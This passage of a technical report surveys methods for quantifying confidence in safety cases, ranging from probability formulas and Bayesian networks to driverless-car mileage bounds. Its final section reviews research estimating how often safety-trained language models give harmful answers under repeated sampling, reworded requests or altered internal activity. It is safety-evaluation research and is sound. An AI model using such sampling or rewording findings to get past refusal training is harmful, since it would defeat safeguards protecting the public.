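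At the lowest level, the assessor estimates the probability that a claim is true given the evidence. A high value does not show that the evidence was any good. Suppose an assessor is 95 percent sure that a program is correct before a review, and that a correct program passes the review 99 percent of the time and a faulty one 90 percent of the time. After a pass, confidence is 95.4 percent, and almost all of it was there already. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore first check how well the evidence discriminates, for example with a measure from the statistician I. J. Good:

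log [ P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false) ]

This is zero when the evidence is equally likely either way. For the review it is log(0.99 / 0.90), which is close to zero.

### Combining several subclaims

Most claims rest on more than one subclaim, and the right calculation depends on how the subclaims support the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby apply several formulas to three subclaims held with confidence 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

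| Method | Calculation | Result | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 0.55 | All the subclaims must be true, and their connections are unknown |
| Product | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.612 | All must be true, and they are independent |
| Conditional chain | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 | All must be true, and each builds on the ones before |
| Average | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) / 3 | 0.85 | Each covers its own equal share of the possible problems |
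| Largest single value | max(0.90, 0.85, 0.80) | 0.9 | The weaker subclaims remove only doubts that the strongest also removes |
| Product of doubts | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 0.997 | Each supports the whole claim in a different way, and their doubts are independent |

The same three inputs can leave anywhere from 0.3 percent to 45 percent doubt, a factor of 150, depending on how they are combined. The method of combining them may therefore deserve more of an assessor's attention than whether a subclaim should get 0.80 or 0.85.

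The conditional chain needs two further judgements. For the protection system, the first subclaim might be that the specification is right, with probability 0.90. If it is, the program meets the plant's needs with probability 0.89, and if both are true, the installed copy is correct with probability 0.95. Bloomfield and Rushby use the chain for a plan to take an AI system offline after a new kind of cyberattack, because each stage of the plan depends on the one before.

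Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the sum of doubts and the product for every step, because the logic of an argument requires every subclaim to be true. They no longer recommend either for general use. Both lower confidence at each level, so the top claim of a large case always gets a low figure. With 100 independent subclaims at 99 percent each, the product gives 37 percent confidence and the sum of doubts gives zero confidence. Neither result depends much on how the argument fits together.

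The 37 percent is still the correct probability that all 100 subclaims are true. It may be too low for the top claim because a system can be safe even when one of the reasons given for its safety is wrong. But sometimes the top claim is just a list, such as "the system controls all the identified hazards", and is false if any item is false. The low figure is then a fair warning about how much a reader has to believe to accept the case. Bloomfield and Rushby keep both formulas as supplementary checks for this kind of weakness.

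### Two diverse legs and a doubtful sideclaim

The product of doubts suits two-legged arguments, such as using testing and static analysis together to show that a program has no unreachable code. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that testing gives 95 percent confidence and static analysis 90 percent. Multiplying the doubts gives 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so the combined confidence is 99.5 percent. The argument also includes a sideclaim that the legs are diverse and independent enough. With 90 percent confidence in this sideclaim, the method gives an overall confidence of 0.995 × 0.90, or about 89.5 percent.

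This is lower than the 95 percent from testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby take it as a sign that diversity adds little when the sideclaim is weak, but that cannot explain why a second favourable leg should reduce confidence. The multiplication gives the claim no credit at all if the sideclaim is false. If the legs turn out not to be diverse, however, the testing leg is as good as it was before, and the method's own rule for overlapping legs would give 95 percent. Counting both possibilities gives

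0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.9905

The answer should therefore be about 99 percent if the only concern is that the legs overlap. The 89.5 percent would be right if a false sideclaim made both legs worthless, for example because the engineers had tested and analysed the wrong program. In that case the 95 percent for testing alone was also too high, because it was calculated without accounting for that doubt. For each sideclaim, an assessor has to ask how much of the argument would still hold if it were false.

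The 99.5 percent can also be too high, because each leg's figure already includes the assessor's initial confidence in the claim, and multiplying the doubts counts it twice. Suppose the assessor was 80 percent sure before seeing either leg, which is odds of 4 to 1. Testing alone raises the odds to 19 to 1, and static analysis alone raises them to 9 to 1, so the two legs multiply the odds by 4.75 and 2.25. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they give odds of 4 × 4.75 × 2.25 = 42.75 to 1, or 97.7 percent. The remaining doubt is 2.3 percent, more than four times the 0.5 percent found by multiplying the doubts. For an assessor who began at 50 percent, the two calculations nearly agree.

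The other weak point is the assumption that the legs are independent. If two legs each give 49 percent confidence, multiplying their doubts leaves 26 percent doubt, or 74 percent confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby show that the true confidence could be anything from 49 percent, if both legs remove exactly the same doubts, to 98 percent, if they remove entirely different ones.

### Averaging over hazards

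When an argument divides a claim by hazard, Bloomfield and Rushby weight each hazard by its share of the total risk. In their example, Hazard 1 alone has 60 percent of the risk, Hazard 2 alone has 30 percent, and everything else, including both hazards at once, has 10 percent. Confidence in the three subclaims is 90, 95 and 80 percent. The weighted average is

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.905

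Multiplying by 99 percent confidence that the division is complete gives 89.6 percent.

If the parent claim is that the system controls every hazard, this cannot be right, because an assessor who is only 80 percent sure about the third group cannot be more than 80 percent sure about all three. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100 percent gives a lower limit of 65 percent, so confidence in the parent claim lies between 65 and 80 percent. If the doubts are independent, it is 68 percent.

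A weighted average can give the probability that the system handles a single demand. If 60 percent of demands come from Hazard 1, and the system handles each kind of demand with the probabilities above, then it handles the next demand with probability 90.5 percent. The average can also describe how much of the total risk the argument addresses. Both are useful, but a safety case usually claims that all the hazards are under control, and a reader who sees "90.5 percent" beside that claim will overestimate the assessor's confidence in it.

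Bloomfield and Rushby also average confidence where the subclaims do not divide up the risk. In one argument that a program is correct, the subclaims are that the oracle is correct (92 percent), the program passed its tests (97 percent) and the specification is correct (99 percent). They average these to 96 percent, but the argument needs all three subclaims to be true, and the product is 88 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the subclaims depend on one another, so they also analyse the example with the Bayesian network in which a wrong specification misleads both the program and the oracle.

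### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent a shared cause of error, which the simple formulas leave out. Suppose one team carries out two analyses, either of which would be enough to justify a claim. There is a 10 percent chance that the team has misunderstood the plant. Each analysis has a 95 percent chance of being sound if the team has understood the plant, and a 50 percent chance if it has not. The confidence in each analysis by itself is then 90.5 percent.

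Multiplying the doubts as if they were independent gives 0.095 × 0.095, or 0.9 percent. The network gives the chance that both analyses are unsound as

0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.027

The real doubt is three times larger, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the possibility that the team misunderstood the plant.

The drawback is that a full table needs a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, which means 1,024 probabilities for a claim with ten subclaims. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) describes a shortcut by Hobbs and Lloyd, in which the assessor gives each subclaim a weight and chooses two settings for the whole step. This reduces the 1,024 decisions to 12, but it assumes that the subclaims affect the claim in a simple, separable way.

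Software can turn an argument diagram into a Bayesian network automatically, but Bloomfield and Rushby object that the network then has the same shape as the argument. The diagram shows which claims support which, but it seldom shows shared causes, such as one team having written two of the analyses, so somebody has to think of them and add them. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a network only for steps where the subclaims depend on each other in complicated ways.

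### Belief functions

An assessor with strong evidence both for and against a claim and an assessor with no evidence might both give it a probability of 50 percent. Dempster–Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed, can distinguish the two cases because it lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. Belief in a claim is the share of the total belief that supports it. Plausibility is one minus the belief in the claim's opposite, so it also includes the uncommitted share.

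Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, recalculate an example by Ayoub and colleagues, in which two kinds of evidence support a claim that a hazard is rare enough:

| | For the claim | Against it | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Test results | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Combined | 0.815 | 0.111 | 0.074 |

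Dempster's rule multiplies every pair of entries. A pair counts for or against the claim if its entries agree or if only one is uncommitted. The rule discards the contradictory pairs, which total 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.19, and divides the rest by 1 − 0.19 = 0.81. The support for the claim is therefore (0.35 + 0.21 + 0.10) / 0.81 = 0.815. The support against it is 0.111, so its plausibility is 1 − 0.111 = 0.889.

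Discarding the contradictions is dangerous when they make up much of the total. Suppose a test log gives 0.99 support for a claim and leaves 0.01 uncommitted, while a report from the plant gives 0.90 against it and leaves 0.10 uncommitted. The rule discards 89 percent of the total and gives 0.91 for the claim, with less than 0.01 uncommitted. A reader who saw only the result would not know that the two sources conflicted, or that an engineer should investigate the plant's report.

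Researchers have proposed many replacement rules, and safety case methods use several of them. Bloomfield and Rushby see this variety as a sign that nobody has settled how to apply the theory. They also want engineers to resolve evidence against a claim before anyone calculates confidence, so they see little need for a method that weighs evidence for and against the claim.

### Subjective logic

Subjective logic, due to Audun Jøsang, also divides an assessor's opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and adds a base rate, which is the probability the assessor would use without any evidence. If there are r favourable observations and s unfavourable ones, the usual formulas are

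belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Ten successes and no failures give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. The protection system's 4,603 failure-free tests give a belief of 0.9996 and an uncertainty of 0.0004. With a base rate of one half, an opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution obtained by updating a uniform prior, so this part of the method is ordinary Bayesian updating in a different notation.

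The 0.9996 is an opinion about whether the system will handle a demand, but an assessor could easily mistake it for confidence in a claim about the pfd. The same Beta curve gives 99 percent confidence that the pfd is at most 1 in 1,000, but only 37 percent that it is at most 1 in 10,000. Entering 0.9996 as the opinion on either claim would overstate the confidence, slightly for the first and by about 63 percentage points for the second.

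Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to a whole argument in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*. They assign an opinion to each claim, assumption and item of evidence, and give each link a rule for calculating one opinion from another. Independent evidence for the same claim reduces uncertainty, while subclaims about different matters combine by a version of "and" or "or".

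For each link from a premise to a conclusion, the assessor has to give two opinions about the conclusion, one if the premise is true and one if it is false. When the opinions carry no uncertainty, they combine by the rule of total probability. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure of a premise, and would be 95 percent sure of the conclusion if the premise were true and 20 percent sure if it were false. Confidence in the conclusion is then 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.875. Bloomfield and Rushby's multiplication gives only the first term, 0.855. The second term is small here, but it was missing from the calculation with two diverse legs.

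Assumptions need similar treatment. An assessor can leave a claim conditional, as in "the system is safe if operators follow the start-up procedure", or use their opinion of the assumption to calculate an unconditional result. After that calculation, Herd and colleagues mark the assumption as used so that nobody subtracts the same doubt again higher in the argument. They also require reasons for the opinions on each link, much as a confidence argument gives reasons at each claim point.

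In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) update the opinions while a system is running. Their example is a car's camera software that looks for traffic cones at roadworks. In testing it detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956. They attach this opinion to a claim about the software's performance, but the truth of such a claim depends on the detection rate the car needs. In simulated driving, a monitor checks in each frame whether the share of nearby cones missed exceeds a threshold.

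Belief in the claim grows gradually while the monitor finds no violations, but a violation immediately moves part of that belief to disbelief. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues deliberately departed from Bayes' theorem in choosing this penalty. In an ordinary Bayesian update, new failures would have little effect because the test record is so long. One more missed cone would lower the belief only from 95.58 to 95.54 percent.

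A quick reaction makes sense if the road has changed, because the old tests may no longer apply. But the size of the penalty is a design choice, and after a few violations the figure no longer represents how probable anyone thinks the claim is, so it works better as an alarm. A Bayesian model could also react quickly if it included the possibility that conditions had changed since the tests.

### Graydon and Holloway's examination of 12 methods

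Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in 2016 and published a journal version of the study the next year. Five of the methods used Bayesian networks, six used belief functions or related theories, and one used weighted averages. For each method, they tried to reproduce the inventors' own example and then changed it slightly to see whether the answer stayed believable. They found implausible results for nine of the 12. Two of the others had no worked example they could repeat, and the last had an unsuitable example.

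They also looked for evidence that the methods worked, and found very little. The developers of one method had asked 31 master's students to judge sample arguments. The students' judgements differed from the method's results by roughly one step on a five-point scale, which was about as much as a student's own judgements differed when they judged the same argument twice. But the developers had used the same answers to tune the method. For another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed after a presentation that it would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral. None of the experts had any record of the method's results on which to base their opinion.

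One of the altered examples applies the belief-function method of Ayoub and colleagues to a system with 21 hazards. Formal verification supports the claims about 20 of the hazards, each with a sufficiency of 0.80, and the support for the last is 0.815. The method averages these to 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then changed the values for one hazard to 0.05 for the claim and 0.90 against it. The overall figure fell only to 0.765, which would still be acceptable, although the case now contained strong evidence that this hazard was not under control.

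They then merged the 19 hazards with good evidence into one. This left the system and the evidence unchanged, but the bad hazard was now one of three instead of one of 21. Their report gives the new figure as 0.079, which appears to be a slip, because it is the sum of the three values divided by 21. Dividing by three gives 0.555. The correct drop, from 0.765 to 0.555, is much smaller than the one they reported, but it still comes entirely from the choice of how to group the hazards.

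In another example, Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng use a Bayesian network to calculate confidence in an argument that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated its hazards. One input is confidence that the list of hazards is complete.

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% |
| 85% (the original example) | 89.460% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% |

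The network should not give 86 percent confidence that the system is safe when hazards are almost certainly missing from the list. (Bloomfield and Rushby give the lowest input as 0.01 percent, but the NASA report has 0.1 percent.) The error comes from a table of probabilities inside the network. In that table, an incomplete list can undermine the argument only if the missing information was obtainable, and then with a probability of only 20 percent. The published results imply that an incomplete list makes the premises inadequate only about 4 percent of the time. Zhao and his co-authors called their table "very arbitrary" and wanted experts to discuss it, so the example is more evidence of a problem with borrowed numbers than with Bayes' theorem.

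Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should rely on these methods to decide whether a critical system may operate until strong evidence shows that the results are trustworthy. They do not say that the underlying theories are wrong.

### Whether checking the logic first is enough

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these failures arise because the methods use one calculation both to decide whether an argument is sound and to measure its strength. In Assurance 2.0, assessors first deal with defeaters and check the logic. They would not accept a subclaim with a confidence of 5 percent as true or rely on a hazard list that nobody trusts, so they would return the argument to the engineers before calculating an average.

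This check rules out the extreme examples and is good practice whatever method follows, but it does not solve the problem for subclaims that pass. Suppose 19 hazards have 99 percent confidence each and one has 80 percent, and the assessors judge all 20 subclaims to be true. The average is 98 percent, yet confidence that every hazard is under control cannot exceed 80 percent. The method has no rule for how sure an assessor must be before counting a subclaim as true, so there is no limit on how far the weakest accepted subclaim can fall below the rest. Somebody who sees only the final number, and not each subclaim's figure, will miss the 80 percent.

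For the hazard list, Bloomfield and Rushby treat completeness as a sideclaim and multiply confidence in it by confidence in the hazards on the list. If the latter is 90 percent, the result is 89.9 percent with a trusted list and 76.5 percent with 85 percent confidence in the list. These results are much more sensible than the network's. With 0.1 percent confidence in the list, the product would be 0.09 percent. That is a reasonable measure of how far the argument supports the claim, but not of the chance that the system is safe, because a system can be safe even if its engineers kept a poor list.

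Bloomfield and Rushby give a weaker reply to the objection about grouping. In a simple version of the objection, two subclaims have confidence of 95 and 50 percent, and the average is 72.5 percent. Replacing the first with ten smaller subclaims at 95 percent each raises the average to 90.9 percent. They call this contrived and say that if engineers split one test campaign into ten, each part would deserve less confidence than the whole.

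That is true of a test campaign but not of hazards. Anyone who is 95 percent sure that the system controls all leaks must be at least as sure that it controls leaks in each pipe, so splitting the hazard cannot lower the figures. Weighting by risk is a better answer, and Bloomfield and Rushby's formula allows it. If leaks carry half the risk, the ten smaller hazards share that half and the average stays at 72.5 percent. The problem comes from equal weights, which Graydon and Holloway found in every published example over hazards that they examined.

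### What practitioners do

Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. Most relied on checklists, reviews by colleagues and searches for defeaters, and preferred such qualitative methods to calculation. Some doubted that a nuanced assessment could be reduced to a number, or that the number would be trustworthy. Another main obstacle to calculation was the extra work.

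Graydon and Holloway had also worried about the effort these methods require. One method they examined needs 12 network nodes, nine probabilities and a table for every step of the argument. Another needs at least 51 additional diagram elements for each item of evidence. A large case may have thousands of items and steps.

Diemert and Weber have since estimated the effort for three methods. They represent an argument as a regular tree and count the decisions that an assessor has to make. Six published arguments, with an average of about 370 nodes, guided their choice of size. They assume that each decision about evidence takes five minutes and each decision about a step takes 30 seconds, and that software supplies default settings for four steps out of five. For an argument of about 350 nodes, this gives:

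| Method | Decisions | Hours | Decisions without default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 13 | 10,141 |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 14 | 971 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 735 | 26 | 1,716 |

Certus is Diemert and Weber's own method. Assessors describe their belief in words, such as "low" or "certain", and write rules for combining them.

These totals depend mostly on the five minutes assumed for each decision about evidence. With 132 items of evidence, one decision about each takes 11 hours, which is most of the total for Certus and for the Bayesian network. The Dempster–Shafer method takes longer mainly because it requires two decisions about each item: whether to accept the evidence and how sure the assessor is. The second may be quick for someone who has just made the first. If it took one minute, that method's total would fall from 26 hours to about 17. If every decision about evidence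 took half an hour, the three totals would be about 68, 69 and 136 hours.

These estimates don't come from timing real assessors, and the tree is much tidier than a real argument. But two or three working days would add little to the cost of most safety cases, so the time alone would not be a good reason to refuse. It is harder to say whether the result is worth even two days.

Graydon and Holloway suggest three ways to test methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. Researchers could give several assessors the same argument and see whether they reach similar figures. They could also have different engineers write acceptable arguments for one system and check that the calculated confidence stays about the same. These two studies would need only a few dozen engineers and some sample cases. Finally, researchers could compare past confidence figures with later accidents, although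 accidents are rare and most safety arguments are confidential.

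## Failure-probability bounds for vehicles, learned components and language models

Engineers write the rules of a conventional protection system and can check them against a specification. A learned system picks up its behaviour from examples, and nobody can yet check it this way, so Zhao and colleagues expect assessors to depend more on operating records. Their example is the driverless car, which has an extreme safety target and a fast-growing operating record.

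### How far a driverless car has to drive

In 2013 the fatality rate for human drivers in the United States was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they do no worse. They treated each mile as an independent trial, so a mile takes the place of a demand. For 95 percent confidence, the classical count is

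ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, added prior beliefs to this calculation, and extended the work the next year. Before any road tests, their assessor is 90 percent confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The assessor also assumes a fatality rate of at least 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, to allow for hardware failures such as a burst tyre. With these beliefs, CBI requires 69 million miles of road testing. The table also includes an assessor with weaker prior confidence and the same formula's results after one fatality.

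| Miles needed for 95% confidence that the car matches human drivers | Classical | CBI, 90% prior confidence | CBI, 10% prior confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fatality | 275 million | 69 million | 476 million |
| One fatality | 435 million | 1.56 billion | 1.96 billion |

After one death, the confident assessor needs more than 20 times as much driving. As with a protection system, the worst prior now puts the 90 percent probability at the floor, where a death is extremely unlikely.

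Zhao and colleagues also work through a record with 43 fatalities and a claim that the fatality rate is 20 percent below the human rate. Supporting that claim takes 6.4 billion miles with a uniform prior and 79 billion with CBI. Their table also lists a classical figure of 4.97 billion, but that is for the easier claim that such a car beats the human rate. The CBI figure depends heavily on the floor of 10⁻¹⁵, and raising the floor to 10⁻¹¹ would cut the distance to about 34 billion miles. Hardly anyone would seriously consider a rate of 10⁻¹⁵ after 43 fatalities, so an assessor should look for a better-supported floor before ordering more driving.

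The 90 percent belief is even harder to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a relatively simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers could verify by conventional methods. Verification would provide good evidence about the subsystem, but the car could still kill someone in a situation the subsystem fails to recognise. Zhao and colleagues accept that finding support for beliefs this strong needs more research.

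### What the fleets have driven

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports over 270 million driverless miles in five American metropolitan areas through June 2026. This is almost exactly the RAND distance, over which human drivers would have caused about three deaths at the 2013 rate.

The total does not answer the RAND question, because the calculation allows no fatalities and assumes one unchanging car, whereas a fleet's record usually covers several software versions. Someone also has to decide beforehand whether to count a death caused by another driver. Waymo's crash comparisons count every crash its cars were in, regardless of fault.

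Injury-causing crashes are common enough to analyse with simpler statistics. Waymo reports 841 fewer of them than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 percent. This implies about 185 such crashes against an expected 1,026. Chance would move a count of 185 by only about 15 percent either way. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, notes that the company had not previously expressed its results as crashes avoided. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study found that the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

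Waymo reports 95 percent confidence intervals for its crash rates. In an earlier study of 56.7 million miles, it chose outcomes that it could test statistically at that mileage. These are classical methods, and no developer appears to have published a CBI bound for its cars. A developer has little need of a CBI bound for injuries, because the main doubts there concern the comparison with human drivers. Deaths are still rare enough that the choice of prior would greatly affect a bound on their rate.

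Because serious crashes are rare, some analysts have instead counted disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over from the software. Zhao and colleagues think these counts help in planning tests but are dangerous as a measure of safety. Drivers may take over unnecessarily when they are nervous, or miss a real hazard once they trust the car. They may also pay less attention as the software improves, so disengagements could fall partly because drivers are supervising less well. Judging a company on disengagements would also give it a reason to discourage drivers from taking over.

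Software updates are another difficulty. Suppose the first version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough for the confident assessor. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 percent confident of this, it needs about 19 million, and at 80 percent about 170 million. The last figure is larger than the original 69 million because the assessor's only belief about the new version is how it compares with the old one.

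### Counting the decisions of a safety monitor

A car's safety record covers the whole car, but an assessor can also study a single component. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) does this for a monitor that checks the main driving software. Each time the software proposes a manoeuvre, the monitor either allows it or intervenes, and each decision is one demand. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre.

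It matters whether the log records needless interventions separately from missed dangers. Suppose it contains one needless intervention, and the assessor has stated a minimum for the total failure probability but not for each kind of failure. The worst prior then puts the assessor's 90 percent confidence on a monitor that never intervenes needlessly and fails only by missing dangers. Such a monitor could not have produced the log, so confidence falls to zero, and no number of later successes restores it.

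If the log records only "one failure", that same monitor could have produced it, and confidence can recover after a finite number of successes. A vaguer log therefore leads to a more favourable conclusion, which Salako and Muhammad warn can be dangerously optimistic. They propose stating a minimum probability for each kind of failure, which also lets confidence recover with the detailed log. This seems right, since few engineers would believe that a monitor can fail in only one way.

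A test oracle is also harder to build for the monitor than for a reactor. A safe stop does not show that braking was necessary, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Analysts have to reconstruct that from the recorded data, including how other drivers might have reacted. Salako and Muhammad assume that these reconstructions are correct, so the uncertainty they calculate does not include any doubt about the reconstructions.

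### Building a failure probability from small regions

For an image classifier, the assessor can build up the probability of failure on demand (pfd) piece by piece. Zhao, Dong, Huang and colleagues developed a method of this kind for deep learning, in which a network with many layers learns to classify inputs. It has five steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells small enough that every input in a cell has the same correct answer.
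2. Estimate from field data how often real inputs fall in each cell. This is the operational profile.
3. Estimate what share of the inputs in each cell the network gets wrong, by sampling small variations or by formal verification. A network that gives the same answer throughout a cell is locally robust there.
4. Multiply each cell's frequency by its error share and add up the results.
5. Carry the uncertainty in both estimates through to an upper limit on the total.

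The fourth step is to calculate pfd = Σ wᵢλᵢ, where wᵢ is the frequency of cell i and λᵢ is its error share. The following figures are invented, for a road-sign classifier whose cells are grouped by weather.

| Conditions | Share of use | Share misclassified | Contribution to the pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 90% | 0.01% | 0.00009 |
| Rain or dusk | 9.9% | 0.2% | 0.00020 |
| Snow on the sign | 0.1% | 30% | 0.00030 |

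The total is about 0.0006, which satisfies a claim of 1 in 1,000. Half of it comes from snow, although only a thousandth of use is in snow. In a country where snow is ten times as common, the same classifier would have a pfd of about 0.0033 and the claim would be false.

An attraction of the method is that once somebody has labelled one image in a cell, the correct answer for every variation in that cell is known, so a computer can check thousands of variations without human help. But if the assumption in the first step fails and a cell contains both a 30 sign and an 80 sign, the method will count some dangerous errors as correct answers.

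The number of cells is a bigger problem. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10²³⁶ cells even if each pixel is classed only as light or dark. Assessors can examine only a tiny fraction of these, so they have to sample cells or first compress the images into a few features. The operational profile is then itself an estimate, and it is least reliable for the unusual inputs that may dominate the pfd. If the field data included no snow, the estimated frequency of snow would be zero, and even the most thorough robustness check would not reveal the omission.

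An assessor can use a result from this method as the prior belief in CBI and update that belief with the record of later operation, but must keep this record separate from the field data used to build the profile. Zhao and colleagues mention that researchers have already used CBI in safety arguments for deep learning.

### Chance inside the model

Unlike a conventional program, a large language model usually picks each successive token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution. The same prompt can therefore produce a harmless answer on one run and a harmful one on another.

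*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking a single answer to each request can miss harmful behaviour. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

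Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that produces harmful answers more often, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model was 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimate for the original model is then (100 / 2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. In their tests, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

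The result is an estimate, not a bound. It is right on average, but a single run can miss a kind of harm that the alteration does not make common, in which case the estimate will usually be too low. The method also needs a second model to judge which answers are harmful, and access to the internals of the model being tested.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They treat the possible answers as a tree in which each token is a branch, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. They search for branches that lead to harmful answers and add up their probabilities. The sum is a lower bound because unexplored branches can only add to it.

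This is a lower bound, but a safety case needs an upper bound, which Nazeri and colleagues calculate from a random sample using the classical method. In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, the two methods together put the probability of a harmful answer between about 4 in 10 million and 5 percent. Across their experiments, the upper bounds range from 3.8 to 28.4 percent. These bounds are high mainly because the researchers allowed each method only 1,000 tokens, enough for roughly 11 to 95 answers. With about 3,700 harmless answers, the same calculation would give an upper bound of 1 in 1,000.

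The lower bound is still useful as a defeater. If it is above zero, the model cannot be fault-free for that prompt, however many harmless answers it has given. An assessor can then no longer rely on a belief that the system is fault-free, which did most to improve CBI results for protection systems. The bound also depends on the definition of harm. Several of the experiments counted an answer as harmful if it contained at least one of three listed words, which is easy to check but far from what a regulator would mean by harm.

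### From one prompt to harm in use

A model that handles one prompt safely may fail on a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 7 million with the original wording and about 1 in 700 with the worst rewording.

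They also forecast the risk from requests the model has not yet seen. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ, the chance that n new requests include a worse one is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 99.99 percent of requests are below τ, there is a 63 percent chance that 10,000 new requests include at least one above τ. The forecasts worked well on held-out requests, but these came from the same pool of rewordings as the requests used to make the forecasts. The result therefore does not show how well the forecasts would work on requests from the public.

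Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, vary the prompt instead of the answer. They generate artificial prompts from random numbers and make the model always choose its most probable token, so only the prompt is random. To reach rare behaviour, they select the most extreme prompts, generate new prompts near these, and select again. If they keep a tenth of the prompts in each of two rounds, and 30 of the next 100 prompts cause the behaviour, its estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.003. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. They warn that the probabilities are controlled comparisons and "not … estimates of deployment prevalence".

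| Work | What varies by chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nazeri and colleagues | The answer to one fixed prompt | A proven lower bound, with a classical upper limit |
| Angell and colleagues | The answer to each request, then the choice of request from a test set | An estimate and a forecast |
| Eshra and colleagues | The choice among artificial prompts | An estimate |

None of these is a bound on harm in use. To calculate one, an assessor would need to know how often people send each kind of prompt, how likely each kind is to produce a harmful answer, and how often such answers lead to injury or loss. Eshra and colleagues describe an attempt by OpenAI to account for the frequency of each kind of prompt by testing models on conversations like those in deployment. This comes closest to a realistic operational profile, but like any direct sampling, it does not measure very rare events well.

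No published work appears to apply CBI itself to a language model. The calculation would be easy, but it is hard to define the quantity that the prior beliefs and the test record are supposed to be about.

### What counts as a demand

A general-purpose model has no natural unit that corresponds to a demand on a protection system. An assessor could count tokens, answers, conversations or whole tasks, and the failure probability depends on that choice. If an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful error on each action and takes 1,000 actions per task, it has about a 1 percent chance of an error per task. Actions within a task also depend on one another, so it may be safer to treat the task as the demand.

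Including harmless requests can also make a pfd look better than it is. If a model receives a million requests, of which 1,000 ask for dangerous help, and it gives that help in 10 cases, its failure probability is 1 in 100,000 over all requests but 1 in 100 over the dangerous ones. The second figure is closer to the pfd of a protection system, because it covers only requests where the safeguard had to act and does not improve when harmless requests increase.

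A single pfd for everything a general-purpose model does is of little use in a safety case, because it would combine rude answers, faulty code and help with weapons, which have very different consequences. A pfd makes more sense for one function in one setting, such as a filter that must block a defined class of requests. If such requests arrive independently and in realistic proportions, and a reliable oracle checks the result, the classical count applies as it does for a reactor.

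### Attackers and models that recognise tests

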